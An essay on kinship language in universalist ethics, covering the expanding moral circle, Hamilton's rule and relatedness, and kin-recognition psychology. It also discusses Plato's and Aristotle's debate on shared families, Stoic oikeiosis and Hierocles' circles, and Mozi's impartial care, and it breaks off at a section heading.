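# Calling strangers family: kinship language in universalist ethics and the widening of moral concern

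## Family feeling, the moral circle and the problem of universal kinship

Kinship language is the use of family words, such as brother, sister, mother and child, for people outside the speaker's family. Religions, nations and political movements have used it for more than two thousand years to ask people to care about strangers. At a trade union conference today, the chair may call "Brother Evans" to the microphone without ever having met him, and Evans may address a thousand delegates as brothers and sisters. Everyone in the hall understands that these words are not literal. If Evans has come to talk about losing his job, the chair is asking the delegates to care somewhat as they would if a brother had lost his.

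It is easier to see how calling strangers family could work among people in a hall than among all of humanity. A brother can count on help partly because his family put him and a few others ahead of everyone else. If everyone is a brother, there is nobody left to put him ahead of. Family feeling might still extend to strangers, so that people care more about them. It might also stop at a new boundary, or weaken until "brother" is little more than a polite form of address, like "sir".

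Kinship language also raises a philosophical difficulty for universalism, the view that all persons, or all beings able to suffer, have a claim to moral concern. Parochialism, by contrast, confines concern to one's own group or weights it strongly towards that group. Blunden and Lane (2024) explain in *Vindicating universalism* that, for humans, universalism rules out making a person's moral standing depend on anyone's relationship with that person, on shared beliefs or feelings, or on a joint project. A kinship metaphor calls people family who are not family in the ordinary sense, so it seems to base their claim on such a relationship. Taken literally, it would leave anyone who turned out not to be a relative with no claim. Probably the best reply is that strangers matter for some other reason, and calling them family only helps people to feel that they matter. But this makes the metaphor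 a tool of persuasion, so its value depends largely on how it affects the people who hear it.

Universalism doesn't require anyone to love their family less. Blunden and Lane distinguish it from impartiality, the demand to give everyone equal weight. A mother can believe that every child on earth counts and still feed her own first, so partiality, the extra weight she gives to those close to her, is compatible with universal concern. The puzzle is how anyone could arrive at universal concern from partiality.

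### The moral circle from Lecky to Singer

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as mattering for their own sake. The Stoic philosopher Hierocles, in about the second century AD, pictured a person's concern as a set of circles widening from the self and the family to all humanity. The Irish historian William Lecky applied this image to the history of morals in *History of European Morals from Augustus to Charlemagne* (1869). He described affections that begin with the family alone and, with "the circle expanding", extend to a person's class and country, then to an alliance of countries and the whole human race, and finally influence how people treat animals. Lecky was defending the idea that human beings have a natural moral sense, and he needed to explain why the best Romans had seen nothing wrong with gladiatorial shows. He answered that each age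 sets its own standard of benevolence, while the direction that people count as virtuous stays the same.

Charles Darwin proposed a mechanism for the widening two years later, in *The Descent of Man*. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021) follows his account through four stages. First, animals acquire social instincts, including a sympathy they feel only for members of their own band. Darwin thought that the bands with the most sympathetic members had raised the most offspring. Second, some animals develop enough memory to recall past conflicts between those instincts and their own appetites, and human beings feel shame when they remember putting appetite before a companion. Third, language lets a community turn its approval and disapproval into rules. The fourth stage is reason. As tribes merge into nations, Darwin wrote, "the simplest reason" tells each person to extend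 sympathy to fellow citizens he has never met, and after that "there is only an artificial barrier" between him and the people of all nations and races. Darwin placed sympathy for animals among the latest moral acquisitions and expected it to spread from a few people to the many by teaching and example.

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the phrase "expanding circle". *The Expanding Circle* (Singer 1981) accepts that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and members of one's community, but it attributes the later widening of concern to the capacity for reasoning and holds that biology alone can't explain human ethics. Roughly, people who defend their conduct to others have to give reasons that those others could accept too, and anyone can give "he is my brother" as a reason in someone's favour.

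In Darwin's account of the widening circle, people first reason that they should extend their sympathy to others, and then come to feel it. In Singer's, reasoning can lead people to conclusions without giving them the feelings to match. These are the two best-known accounts, and neither gives family feeling the role that preachers and politicians have given it. Lecky's sequence, which starts with the family, may not even describe how individuals develop, since young children already judge that people have duties to strangers.

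Research on recent history also tends to explain the widening of moral concern without kinship. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* collects signs that the circle has widened: governments have shown more respect since the early 1980s for rights against torture, political killing and arbitrary imprisonment, and an Argentinian court in 2015 declared an orangutan named Sandra a "nonhuman being" with basic rights. For the human cases, the chapter relies on the sociologist Christian Welzel, who compared about 50 countries using surveys at least ten years apart. Where more people had come to value free choice and equal opportunity, citizens' and women's rights scored higher at the end of the period. This is a correlation between countries, and the surveys had no question about whether people thought of strangers as brothers, so kinship language could still have helped. Blunden and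 Lane offer a different explanation, also without kinship language. They argue that universalist norms persist because they let large groups of strangers cooperate, and that the norms do this best when people hold them for their own sake.

### Kin selection and Hamilton's rule

Evolution helps explain why family feeling exists. Natural selection makes a heritable trait more common when its carriers leave more surviving offspring than others do. As *Extraordinary siblings* explains, a trait can also spread by raising the number of offspring among its carriers' relatives, which biologists call kin selection. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene that leads a bird to feed its sister's chicks often helps copies of itself survive. The gene can therefore spread even if the bird raises fewer chicks of its own.

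The British biologist William Hamilton put the condition into a formula in 1964. A gene for helping spreads when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so a gene for helping a sibling will spread if the helper loses one offspring and the sibling gains more than two. First cousins have an r of 0.125, so a cousin would have to gain more than eight. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he wouldn't give his life for a drowning brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins.

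In its simple form, the formula is exact only when selection is weak, the effects of genes add together and there is no inbreeding. In its most general form, according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, it applies to every case of natural selection, even when r is zero. Biologists reasonably disagree about how much such a general rule explains. Neither point affects what follows, which depends only on what r measures.

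Many people take r to be the share of genes that two individuals have in common. It is actually how much more likely they are to share a gene than two random members of the population. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give the formula

r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

where Q is the gene sharing of the pair and Q̄ is the population average. The top of the fraction is the pair's lead over the average, and the bottom is the largest lead that any pair could have. Identical twins score 1. A pair of average strangers scores 0.

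A small example shows why the average is subtracted. Suppose that 30 in every 100 people carry a gene for helping whoever is nearest. Thirty percent of their help goes to other carriers and 70 percent to non-carriers, so both groups gain equally per head. But only the carriers give something up to help, so the gene becomes rarer, however valuable the help is. It can spread only if carriers receive the help more often than they would by chance, and helping relatives is one way to make that happen.

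### Why sharing 99.9 percent of genes does not make everyone kin

Any two human beings are about 99.9 percent identical in their genes. In 1978 the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn used this kind of figure to argue against kin selection. If relatedness, r, were the share of genes two people have in common, it would be close to 1 for every pair, and evolution should have made everyone altruistic towards everyone else. Other writers have welcomed this conclusion as a biological basis for universal brotherhood. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, a study of which shooting victims people would save, revisits a version of this idea. It correctly notes that the 50 percent figure for siblings refers only to the 0.1 percent of genes that vary, and then treats it as an open empirical question whether people also act to preserve the 99.9 percent they all share.

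The formula settles most of this. Take 0.999 as the population average. For each gene, a pair of siblings has a one-half chance of having inherited the same copy from a parent. In the other half of cases they match about as often as anyone else does, 0.999 of the time. Their total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.9995, and so

siblings: r = (0.9995 − 0.999) / (1 − 0.999) = 0.0005 / 0.001 = 0.5

strangers: r = (0.999 − 0.999) / (1 − 0.999) = 0

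The 99.9 percent of DNA that strangers share cancels out when relatedness (r) is calculated, and a gene that everybody already carries cannot become more common, whoever helps whom. If help gives the recipient ten more offspring, Hamilton's rule with the mistaken r of 0.999 predicts that a gene for helping strangers would spread whenever the helper gives up fewer than 9.99 offspring. With the correct r of 0, that gene can't spread if helping reduces the helper's offspring at all, while a gene for helping siblings spreads whenever the helper gives up fewer than 5.

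(Krupp and Maciejewski count only copies that two individuals have inherited from a common ancestor, which makes the average close to zero in a very large population and leaves r equal to Q. The siblings still come out at 0.5. The version above counts every match, because that is how the 99.9 percent argument counts.)

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins answered Washburn in a 1979 paper, "Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection". Dawkins thought the popular reply, that r covers only genes inherited from a recent common ancestor, missed the point, since a gene has the same effects however two individuals came to share it. He imagined a population of universal altruists, all carrying a gene U. Every act of help benefits another U carrier, so Washburn's reasoning seems to hold. Then a few individuals appear with a gene K, which leads them to help only close relatives. Their help goes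 disproportionately to other K carriers, while U carriers help both kinds, so K spreads at U's expense. A population of universal altruists can therefore exist for a while, but kin selection won't maintain it.

Relatedness also depends on the population it is measured against. Pizzari and Foster (2008), in *Sperm Sociality*, start with a gene that has two equally common forms. Unrelated people match half the time and sisters three-quarters of the time, which gives sisters the usual relatedness (r) of 0.5. Their next example is two half-sister queens in one honeybee colony, who fight until one is dead. Measured against all the bees in the population, the queens are related at about 0.25. Measured against the colony, where they are each other's only rivals for the throne, their relatedness is −1. In Krupp and Maciejewski's model, a negative value can favour spite, meaning harm that also reduces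 the fitness of the one who inflicts it. When an animal lives among close kin (0.8 on their scale) and meets an unrelated individual, r is −4, and harming the outsider can evolve even if the attacker loses up to four times as much fitness as the victim. Nobody should draw conclusions about human politics directly from a model like this, but it does show that the mathematics of kin selection requires outsiders. Relatedness is measured relative to the population average, so if some individuals are above it, others must be below.

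Actual kinship still strongly influences how people cooperate. *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages*, a study of farming communities in southwest China, found that people cooperated mainly, though not exclusively, along kinship lines. Calling a whole country a family appeals to a bond that is strong partly because it is selective.

### How people recognise relatives

None of this prevents people from caring about strangers. In *Passion and compassion*, Park and Ackerman call it a common error to treat Hamilton's rule as something people follow in their heads. They find almost no evidence that humans or other animals respond to exact degrees of relatedness. Rough rules seem to have evolved instead, such as being responsive to whoever grew up in the same home. Because these rules are imprecise, a person may mistakenly respond to a stranger as though to a brother, which gives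 the kinship metaphor its best chance of working.

Kin psychology covers the feelings and judgements people have towards relatives and the cues that trigger them. Park, Schaller and Van Vugt review those cues in *The Psychology of Human Kin Recognition*. Location and early company are the oldest. Warblers treat any egg in their nest as their own, and newly hatched goslings followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz as if he were their mother. In humans, the number of years two people have lived in the same household predicts both sexual aversion and willingness to help, though older siblings, who can see their mother caring for a new baby, rely less on this cue.

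Resemblance is another cue to kinship. In experiments, people said they were more willing to help children whose photographs had been altered to look like them. In 2005, Lisa DeBruine tested whether people respond to resemblance as a sign of kinship or just like anyone similar to themselves. Students rated opposite-sex faces that resembled their own as more trustworthy but less sexually attractive, as a response to kinship would predict but general liking would not. Similar attitudes also seem to act as a cue. In a reaction-time experiment by Park and Schaller, participants associated a person who shared their views with family more readily than a person who didn't.

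Park and colleagues treat kin recognition as a detection problem with two possible errors: treating a non-relative as kin (a false positive) and failing to recognise a relative (a false negative). Any rule that reduces one error increases the other, so the best balance depends on how many relatives are around and how harmful each error is. From this they predict that people who grew up with many relatives nearby, in large families or in the countryside, will more readily respond to non-relatives as kin. This could explain the finding that country people help strangers more often, but it remains a hypothesis.

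There is much less evidence for the effect of words than for the effects of faces and households. Park and colleagues observe that groups deliberately use terms like "fraternity", "brotherhood" and "soul sisters" to arouse emotions that people normally keep for relatives. They offer, as an untested conjecture, that a shared surname might make a stranger seem more similar than a shared first name would. They also suggest, without citing an experiment, that people may feel stronger duties towards those whom others call brothers. Park and Ackerman point out that researchers can't create familiarity on demand in a laboratory, because it develops as years of contact change how two people see each other. This is a reason to doubt that calling strangers "brothers" could have the same effect as growing up with them.

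Calling a stranger "brother" may also create a sense of duty. People learn what brothers owe each other, and a listener who accepts the label may feel bound by those duties even without any warm feeling. A duty based on a rule should hold for anyone the rule covers, including people who look, talk and live differently, whereas a feeling that depends on cues of similarity should weaken toward them.

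There is already reason for caution about the cue route. For most of human history, relatives lived in the same clan or tribe, so membership of a foreign group was strong evidence that someone was not kin. In 2006, Stefan Stürmer and his colleagues found that empathy did little to increase helping when the person in need came from another cultural group. An earlier experiment by Daniel Batson and others found that the usual link between empathy and helping disappeared once helping became burdensome. Universalists need family feeling to persist when the stranger is foreign and helping is burdensome.

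### Extension, boundary shift and dilution

When a preacher or politician persuades people to call a new group of strangers their brothers, three outcomes are possible. In extension, family feeling reaches the strangers and no other group is newly excluded. In a boundary shift, more people count as family, but those still outside fare no better than before, or worse. In dilution, people use the family word more widely, but the feeling and duties attached to it weaken.

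People can praise brotherhood under all three outcomes, so telling them apart requires measuring how people treat at least three groups: their actual family, the people the word newly covers, and the people it still leaves out. For example, a person could be given 100 coins on three separate occasions and decide how many to share with a sibling, then with a fellow believer, then with someone of another faith. The invented figures below show what each outcome would look like after a year of sermons about the brotherhood of believers.

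| | To a sibling | To a fellow believer | To someone of another faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sermons | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Extension | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Boundary shift | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| Dilution | 30 | 11 | 10 |

A study that measured only generosity between believers could not distinguish extension from a boundary shift, since both rows have 25 in that column. This mistake is easy to make because members report, and visitors notice, the warmth inside a movement. An unchanged 10 in the last column would also count as a boundary shift here, because the circle would be larger but its edge just as hard. Where the word covers literally everyone, nobody is left to measure in that column, but whether speakers really use it so widely is worth checking. Dilution is easy to miss because more and more people may agree in surveys that all men are brothers while nobody gives up anything for it,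 so the measure has to involve a real sacrifice.

A fair test also needs a comparison group that hears the same message with a neutral word, such as "members" or "neighbours". Unions and churches that use family words also meet every week and share hardships. Because regular contact is one of the cues that trigger kin psychology, warmth among their members isn't by itself evidence that the words had any effect.

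The outcomes can also follow one another. A small persecuted group might use "brother" with strong feeling and only for its own members, then grow, admit outsiders and find that the word has lost its force. Lecky half expected something like this. He thought that nothing brought out "the true sentiment of fraternity" more grandly than a nation's struggle against oppression, and that the triumph of liberty would probably weaken people's moral capacities along with the need for them. He offered no measurement, and he was generalising about nations with Victorian confidence. His worry is still useful, because he also believed that the moral circle was expanding.

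### Kinship by descent and kinship by role

Claims that strangers are family come in two kinds. In kinship by descent, people are called family because they share an ancestor, parent or creator, such as the same first couple or one God. In kinship by role, someone is called a parent, child or sibling because they act as one towards another person.

Common descent links everyone, including people who will never meet and people who behave badly, and the link remains when people move away. But knowing about a blood tie may not produce much feeling. Park and Ackerman describe studies of brothers and sisters who had sex with each other in ways that could have led to children. These siblings were more likely than others in the research to have spent time apart in childhood. Park and Ackerman suggest that even people who are fully aware that they are siblings may lack the normal aversion if they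 didn't grow up together. If knowing that they have the same mother can have so little effect on people, knowing that they share an ancestor from thousands of years ago would seem to have even less. Researchers have since tested that expectation directly by telling people that they share ancestors.

The opposite case is a form of arranged marriage once practised in China, in which a family adopted an infant girl and raised her with her future husband. These marriages had lower birth rates and more adultery and divorce than other marriages, apparently because growing up together had made the couple feel like brother and sister, even though everyone knew they were unrelated and the family intended them to marry. Both findings concern sexual aversion, and generosity may develop differently. But the number of years people have lived with an older sibling also predicts how much they will do for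 that sibling, so the comparison probably applies at least partly to helping.

Kinship based on role therefore has a stronger basis in kin psychology than kinship based on common descent, but it extends to far fewer people. A person can foster a child, nurse a neighbour or support a workmate through a long strike, but can do this for only a limited number of people. Park and Ackerman think that people most often respond to non-relatives as kin in close friendships, and few people have more than a handful of close friends. Roles also bring rank. Sharing an ancestor places neither person above the other, but someone who takes on a parent's duties towards strangers may expect a parent's authority over them.

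## Plato, Aristotle and the Stoic Hierocles on calling others family

Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930), written around 375 BC, contains one of the earliest detailed plans for turning fellow citizens into family. The main speaker, Socrates, designs an ideal city and proposes telling its citizens a lie. He would tell them that they only dreamed their childhood and education, and that they were really under the ground, where they and their weapons took shape until the earth, their mother, gave birth to them. They should therefore defend the land as they would a mother, and regard the other citizens as brothers born of the same earth. Socrates can hardly bring himself to tell this story. His companion Glaucon (Plato's brother in real life) doubts that the first generation would believe it, but thinks their descendants might. Socrates replies that even this would make people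 readier to care for the city and for one another.

The citizens are brothers by descent from an invented parent, but the story also ranks them. A god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who help them, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Since they are all kin, gold parents will sometimes have a brass child. The rulers must send that child down to the workers without pity, and must promote a worker's child who has gold. Plato also relies on force, not just brotherly feeling, to keep peace in the city. As soon as the story is over, the rulers and soldiers look for a campsite from which they can put down rebellion inside the city and repel attacks from outside.

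The fifth book of the *Republic* goes much further for the guardians, Plato's name for the rulers and soldiers together. They have no private homes or families. Officials raise their children in common, and no parent knows which child is his or her own. Instead, Plato has each man call every boy born in the seventh or tenth month after his wedding his son, and every girl his daughter, and the children call him father. Children born in the same period regard one another as brothers and sisters. A guardian will therefore always feel that any other guardian he meets is a relative.

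Socrates wants a city whose people are glad and sorry about the same things. He says that when a man hurts his finger, the whole man feels the pain, and a city should react the same way when one citizen suffers. Private families prevent this, because members of different households call different people "mine". Socrates asks whether the law should prescribe only the family names or also the respect, care and obedience that people owe their parents, and Glaucon answers that it would be absurd to use the names without the deeds. A young guardian will then hold back from hitting an older one, partly from awe, since the man might be his father, and partly from fear, since others would defend the man as his sons and brothers. Glaucon later adds that soldiers who call one another brother, father and son would be the least likely to desert each other.

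The arrangement would probably work better among guardians of the same age than between generations. Children who grow up together in the common nursery might well come to feel like siblings, but a man has no such history with the boys he calls his sons. (Plato also lets these brothers and sisters marry if the lot pairs them and the oracle at Delphi approves. The unhappy Chinese marriages between people who had grown up together suggest that they wouldn't be keen.)

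### Where Plato's kinship stops

Neither device extends kinship beyond the city, and the second excludes most of the people in it. In the story about the earth, the farmers and craftsmen are the guardians' brothers, but in daily life they call the guardians saviours and helpers, and the guardians call them supporters and wage-payers.

Plato recognises a weaker kinship among all Greeks. He calls a fight between Greek cities faction rather than war, because he regards it as a quarrel among relatives. His guardians won't burn Greek houses, ravage Greek land or keep Greek slaves. But Greeks and non-Greeks are "enemies by nature", and the guardians may treat non-Greeks as harshly as the Greeks of Plato's day treated one another. Glaucon even counts it as an advantage that Greeks who spare other Greeks will be more likely to turn against the barbarians. The speakers openly recommend this boundary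 shift. In a later dialogue, the *Statesman*, one of Plato's characters objects to grouping all non-Greeks under a single name. Some readers think this shows that Plato changed his mind, but Shorey, in his notes to Plato, regards it as a purely logical point about classification.

### Aristotle's argument that shared kinship thins out

In his *Politics* (about 350 BC), Plato's former student Aristotle argued that the guardians' common family would defeat its own purpose. Plato wanted all the guardians to say "mine" about the same child. Aristotle began by noting that "all" could mean each man individually, speaking as a father does of his own son, or the men as a group, speaking of a child who belongs to them jointly. He argued that abolishing private families could achieve only the joint kind.

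Aristotle thought that people look after what is their own and take least care of what they share with the greatest number, because each expects someone else to see to it. A large household staff can be less useful than a small one for the same reason. If every citizen has a thousand sons, and any boy is equally the son of any man, then all the men will neglect all the boys. A man who says "my son is doing well" will be speaking only as one of a thousand fathers, and he won't know whether he ever had a child or whether it lived.

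In an ordinary city, by contrast, the same boy is one man's son, another's brother, another's cousin and another's fellow clansman. Each tie connects him to particular people who know about it. Aristotle concluded that it is better to be somebody's actual cousin than a son in Plato's sense. He compared family affection in Plato's city to a little sweet wine mixed into so much water that nobody can taste it. People care about something, he wrote, chiefly because it is their own and because it is the only one they have, and neither would be true of a child under Plato's scheme. He added that the scheme would suit the farmers better than the guardians, since a subject class with weak ties is less likely to rebel.

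This is the first clear argument that widening kinship dilutes it. But the image of wine and water doesn't by itself show that any child would be worse off. Suppose a city has a thousand men and a thousand boys, and each man has ten hours a week for his sons. In families with one son each, every boy gets ten hours from one father. If every man divides his time equally among all the boys, he gives each of them 36 seconds, and each boy still gets ten hours a week, from a thousand different men. Aristotle therefore needs his earlier point, that a man who shares a duty with 999 others will leave it to them, or else the further point that a child gains very little from 36 seconds with a near stranger. Both are plausible. (His thousand sons probably overstate the case, since Plato's rule about months gives each man only some of the city's children.)

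Another of Aristotle's objections fits awkwardly with his comparison of family feeling among the guardians to a little wine in a lot of water. Plato moves children between classes according to the metal in them. Aristotle warned that these children would stop calling the people they had left brothers and fathers, and would therefore lose their fear of committing crimes against them. This implies that the names help restrain violence, much as Plato claimed. If family feeling among the guardians were as diluted as Aristotle said, losing the names should make little difference. Perhaps Aristotle could still be right on both counts, because a man needs much less feeling to keep from hitting someone than to bring up a child.

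Most of the argument depends on Plato having abolished the family. If parents keep their children and everyone else is only asked to act a little like an uncle, then each child still has someone in particular responsible for them, and parents still know which children are theirs and may have only one. Aristotle's own policy on property suggests a similar arrangement. He wanted people to own things privately but share their use, as the Spartans did with their slaves, horses and dogs. He argued that people take more pleasure in what is their own, and that nobody can be generous without something of his own to give. He didn't apply this to kinship, but by analogy a man could keep his own sons and be fatherly to other people's.

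Aristotle's point about neglect still applies to the strangers. Each of a person's million new brothers may wait for another to help. Adding universal kinship to the family should therefore do less harm than Plato's plan, but it may also do less good than its supporters hope.

### Stoic oikeiosis

The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, kept the family and tried to explain how concern could grow outward from it. Their term was *oikeiosis*, from *oikos*, the Greek for house. Klein explains in *The Stoic Argument from Oikeiōsis* that a person or thing is *oikeion* when it belongs to someone, either as a relative or as property. Oikeiosis is the process of coming to regard something as one's own in this way. *The Role of Perception in Hierocles*, Valk's 2023 master's thesis, describes it more simply as adopting someone into the family.

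The process starts when a newborn animal perceives its own body, becomes attached to it and at once tries to keep itself alive. Later, in many species, the animal becomes attached to its young. The Roman writer Cicero, summarising the Stoics in 45 BC, argued that nature would be inconsistent if it wanted animals to breed but did nothing to make them love their offspring. He then argued that the natural fellowship of all human beings arises from parental love, so that, simply because both are human, one person should not seem alien to another (translated in Sorabji, 2024, *An Application of Social oikeiōsis (Affiliation) to Other Humans*).

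That last step is a large one, because a mother who loves her baby has no obvious reason to love a stranger's, and an animal that protects itself has even less reason to protect its rivals. Zamora Calvo (2017) notes in *Los estoicos y la cuestión de la familiaridad (οἰκείωσις)* that some scholars speak of a "fracture" in the theory between love of self and love of humankind. Klein reports that scholars disagree about how the Stoics joined the two, and even about whether they did.

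### Hierocles' circles and his advice on names

The theory's best-known image is Hierocles' set of circles, which Lecky later applied to the history of morals. *Hierocles the Stoic* (Ramelli, 2009) dates him to the first half of the second century AD. Part of his advice on relatives survives because Stobaeus copied it into an anthology of Greek writing some three centuries later.

Each person, Hierocles wrote, stands at the centre of many circles. The smallest surrounds the mind and contains the body. The second holds parents, siblings, wife and children, and the third holds uncles, aunts, grandparents, cousins and the children of siblings. Then come the people of one's local district, one's tribe, one's city, the neighbouring towns and one's nation, and the outermost circle contains the whole human race. (Pope Francis rejected concentric circles as a picture of Christian love in 2025.)

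Hierocles then gave two instructions. The first was to keep pulling the circles towards the centre by treating the people in each circle more like those in the next one in. He admitted that goodwill falls as blood ties become more distant, and asked for an effort to make up some of the difference. The second instruction, much narrower in scope, was to change what one calls people.

| People | How to treat them | What to call them |
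|---|---|---|
| Uncles, aunts and cousins | More like parents and siblings | Father, mother, brother |
| More distant relatives | More like close relatives | Uncle, nephew or cousin, according to age |
| Fellow citizens, foreigners and the rest of humanity | More like members of the next circle in | No instruction survives |

In the surviving text, Hierocles's sentence about the new names mentions only relatives. In Ramelli's edition, the passage belongs to an extract on relatives, separate from those on country, parents and siblings. Popular accounts often extend the names to everybody. An essay in Epoché Magazine, for example, describes Hierocles as telling people to treat strangers as they treat their closest family, and suggests that they could start with their relatives and move on to strangers after some practice.

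One line in Hierocles recommends treating older men and women as grandparents, uncles or aunts, and people of one's own age as cousins. Mencius had asked for something similar in China about four centuries earlier. Some words are missing just before the line, so nobody can be sure whether Hierocles meant distant relatives or unrelated people. Even if he meant unrelated people, the line in Sorabji's translation is about how to treat them, and the advice on what to call people comes later.

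Hierocles believed that strangers could become one's own. In other extracts that Epoché Magazine quotes, he wrote that through reason we win over people with no blood tie to us and gain allies, and he described human parents as images of Zeus, the parent everyone shares. He also called it madness to chase after people who feel no affection for us while neglecting those who are close to us by nature. His argument from common descent covered all of humanity, but as far as anyone can tell, he prescribed his practical exercise only within the extended family.

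Hierocles expected that calling a cousin "brother" would show the cousin that the speaker cared and strengthen the pull that draws the circles together. He offered no evidence for the second claim, which is a prediction about psychology. Sorabji points out that people in India may call cousins brothers, and that people in England may call a kind older woman "Auntie" even when she is no relation. These customs show that kinship terms can spread easily, but people may well say "Auntie" because they are already fond of the woman. Sorabji also doubts that Stoic exercises had anything to do with the kindness his neighbours showed one another during the Covid pandemic. He thinks attention to the outer circles could have been more useful earlier, to legislators writing laws on sick pay and job security.

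### Does adding kin weaken the family?

According to Epoché Magazine, the philosopher Julia Annas strongly doubts that calling an uncle "father" would bring him much closer. She thinks it might instead weaken feeling for both the uncle and the actual father. Aristotle had the same worry, but here it applies to a plan that keeps the family.

Whether it holds depends on where the extra care comes from. Suppose a woman spends 90 hours a year helping her relatives: 15 hours for each of the four people closest to her, and 3 hours for each of ten aunts, uncles and cousins. If she treats all fourteen alike without adding time, each gets about 6.4 hours, so the ten gain but the four lose more than half their time with her. To bring everyone up to 15 hours, she would need 210 hours a year. Hierocles, however, asked people only to shorten the distance. With 20 extra hours taken from her leisure, she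 could raise each of the ten from 3 hours to 5 without taking any from the four.

Adding new relatives to the existing family therefore need not dilute kinship, as long as they are few or the duties owed to them are light. No one has 20 spare hours for every human being, but a person can show everyone restraint, such as not robbing or attacking them, and do them small favours. Cicero took roughly this position in *On Duties*. He listed things that people should not refuse even to a stranger because they are so little trouble to give, such as honest advice or a light from one's fire. He also thought that people best preserve the fellowship of the human race by showing the most kindness to those closest to them.

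### The objection from the *Theaetetus* commentary

An anonymous ancient critic, whose commentary on Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus* partly survives on papyrus, thought the whole approach failed as a theory of justice. Zamora Calvo follows the scholars who place him in the last decades BC, before Hierocles, though others prefer a later date.

The Stoics had made oikeiosis, or attachment, the starting point of justice. The commentator, a follower of Plato, replied that justice requires people to treat another person's claims as equal to their own, and attachment is never equal. People care more about some parts of their own bodies than about others, and more about themselves than about their neighbours. He illustrated the conflict with a shipwreck in which only one of two wise men can survive. Each man's attachment to himself conflicts with the other's equal claim, and more attachment of the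 same kind can't resolve this. He concluded that justice must have a higher source, in the effort to become like God.

He kept part of the Stoic idea. According to Zamora Calvo, he distinguished people's attachment to goods they want for themselves from a caring attachment, which also extends to their neighbours as though they were in some way equals. He accepted that people care about others and denied only that this caring could be the foundation of justice.

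Hierocles had already granted the objection's main premise when he wrote that distance in blood takes away some goodwill. He could reply that his exercise was meant to reduce this inequality, not remove it. Universalism is compatible with partiality, so it doesn't require equal goodwill either. But the objection still stands wherever justice requires strict equality, as in court, where a judge who favored her cousins would be unjust.

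Modern readings of the Stoics suggest a different answer, in which reason supplies what feeling can't. On Zamora Calvo's reading, people who understand that they are all children of Zeus go beyond ties of blood to ties directed by reason, without giving up their special concern for their own. Klein argues that oikeiosis was mainly a theory about accurate perception, in which animals act suitably because they perceive themselves and their surroundings correctly, and human beings do the same with the help of reason. If Klein is right, a Stoic could say that someone who ignores a stranger's claim has made a mistake about the world, whatever that person feels.

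This is probably the best defence, but it gives family feeling a smaller part. Reason establishes that the stranger counts, and the circles and the names help people to act on that. The shipwreck case would be just as hard if the two men were real brothers, because even if they loved each other dearly, they would still need some other way to decide who gets the plank.

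## Mozi, Mencius and Zhang Zai on family love and care for all

The Chinese thinker Mozi (late fifth to early fourth century BC) and his followers told rulers to care for other people's families as they cared for their own. He founded a disciplined community, part religious order and part army, which sent members to help small states under siege. Translators have called his best-known doctrine, *jian'ai*, universal love, inclusive care and impartial care. It means concern for people's welfare and needn't involve much warmth.

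The Confucians, Mozi's main rivals, thought that care should be strongest for parents and weaker for people further away. About a century after Mozi, the Confucian Mencius accused him of denying that he had a father. In the eleventh century AD another Confucian, Zhang Zai, wrote that all people were his brothers and sisters, and one reader worried that he had adopted Mozi's view.

### Mozi's argument from harm

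Mozi makes his fullest case for care for all in chapter 16 of the *Mozi*, a book his followers compiled. The Chinese Text Project's *兼愛下* provides the chapter in Chinese and in W. P. Mei's English translation. Mozi starts with the disasters of his day, when large states attacked small ones, the strong robbed the weak, and fathers and sons failed each other. He traces these harms to people who hate and injure others, whom he calls partial. He argues that if rulers regarded other states as they regard their own, nobody would invade anyone. Childless old people would have someone to support them, and orphans would have someone to raise them.

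Mozi asks people to look after a friend's father as they would their own, but he doesn't ask them to call strangers "father". Everyone still knows whose father is whose, so his proposal avoids Aristotle's complaint that a son shared by a thousand fathers has nobody to look after him.

The argument has a gap, because a ruler can love his own state best and still leave its neighbours alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word for partiality (*bie*) means excluding other people from one's concern altogether, and the Mohists, Mozi's followers, never seriously considered someone who cares about everybody but cares more about his family.

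### The traveller and the two friends

Mozi's opponents object that impartial care may be good but nobody could practise it. He answers by imagining two men. The partial man says that he can't care for a friend as he does for himself, so he doesn't feed his friend when he is hungry, nurse him when he is ill or bury him when he dies. The impartial man does all of these things. Mozi then asks which man someone would trust with his parents, wife and children if he were leaving for a battle he might not survive, or as an envoy to a distant state. Mozi thinks nobody is foolish enough to choose the partial man. People who reject impartial care in argument would still choose it for their families, so their words conflict with their choices. He then makes the same argument about two rulers in a year of plague.

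The traveller would probably do best with a third man, a loyal friend who loves his own family most and his friends next. Suppose the man he chooses has ten full rations to divide among his own family of four, the traveller's family of four and 92 hungry strangers. The partial man gives the traveller's family nothing. A strictly impartial man gives everybody a tenth of a ration. The loyal friend feeds both families and has two rations left for the strangers. Mozi's impartial man seems the obvious choice largely because Mozi describes him as a good friend.

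Chad Hansen and Bryan Van Norden, two scholars of Chinese philosophy, make a different objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)* also endorses. Even if these are the traveller's only two candidates, his choice shows that he has reason to want other people to be impartial, just as a burglar has reason to want honest neighbours. It doesn't give him a reason to be impartial himself.

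In Mozi's defence, he may only have wanted to show that even partial people have a reason to spread his doctrine, and the traveller case does support that. He also seems to have assumed that anyone who chooses a way of behaving chooses it for the whole of society, in which case it makes no sense to want impartiality from everyone except oneself. But a partial person can reject this assumption, and it is a large part of what a universalist has to prove. The traveller case therefore shows that impartiality is useful in others, but falls well short of showing that it is right.

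### The devoted son

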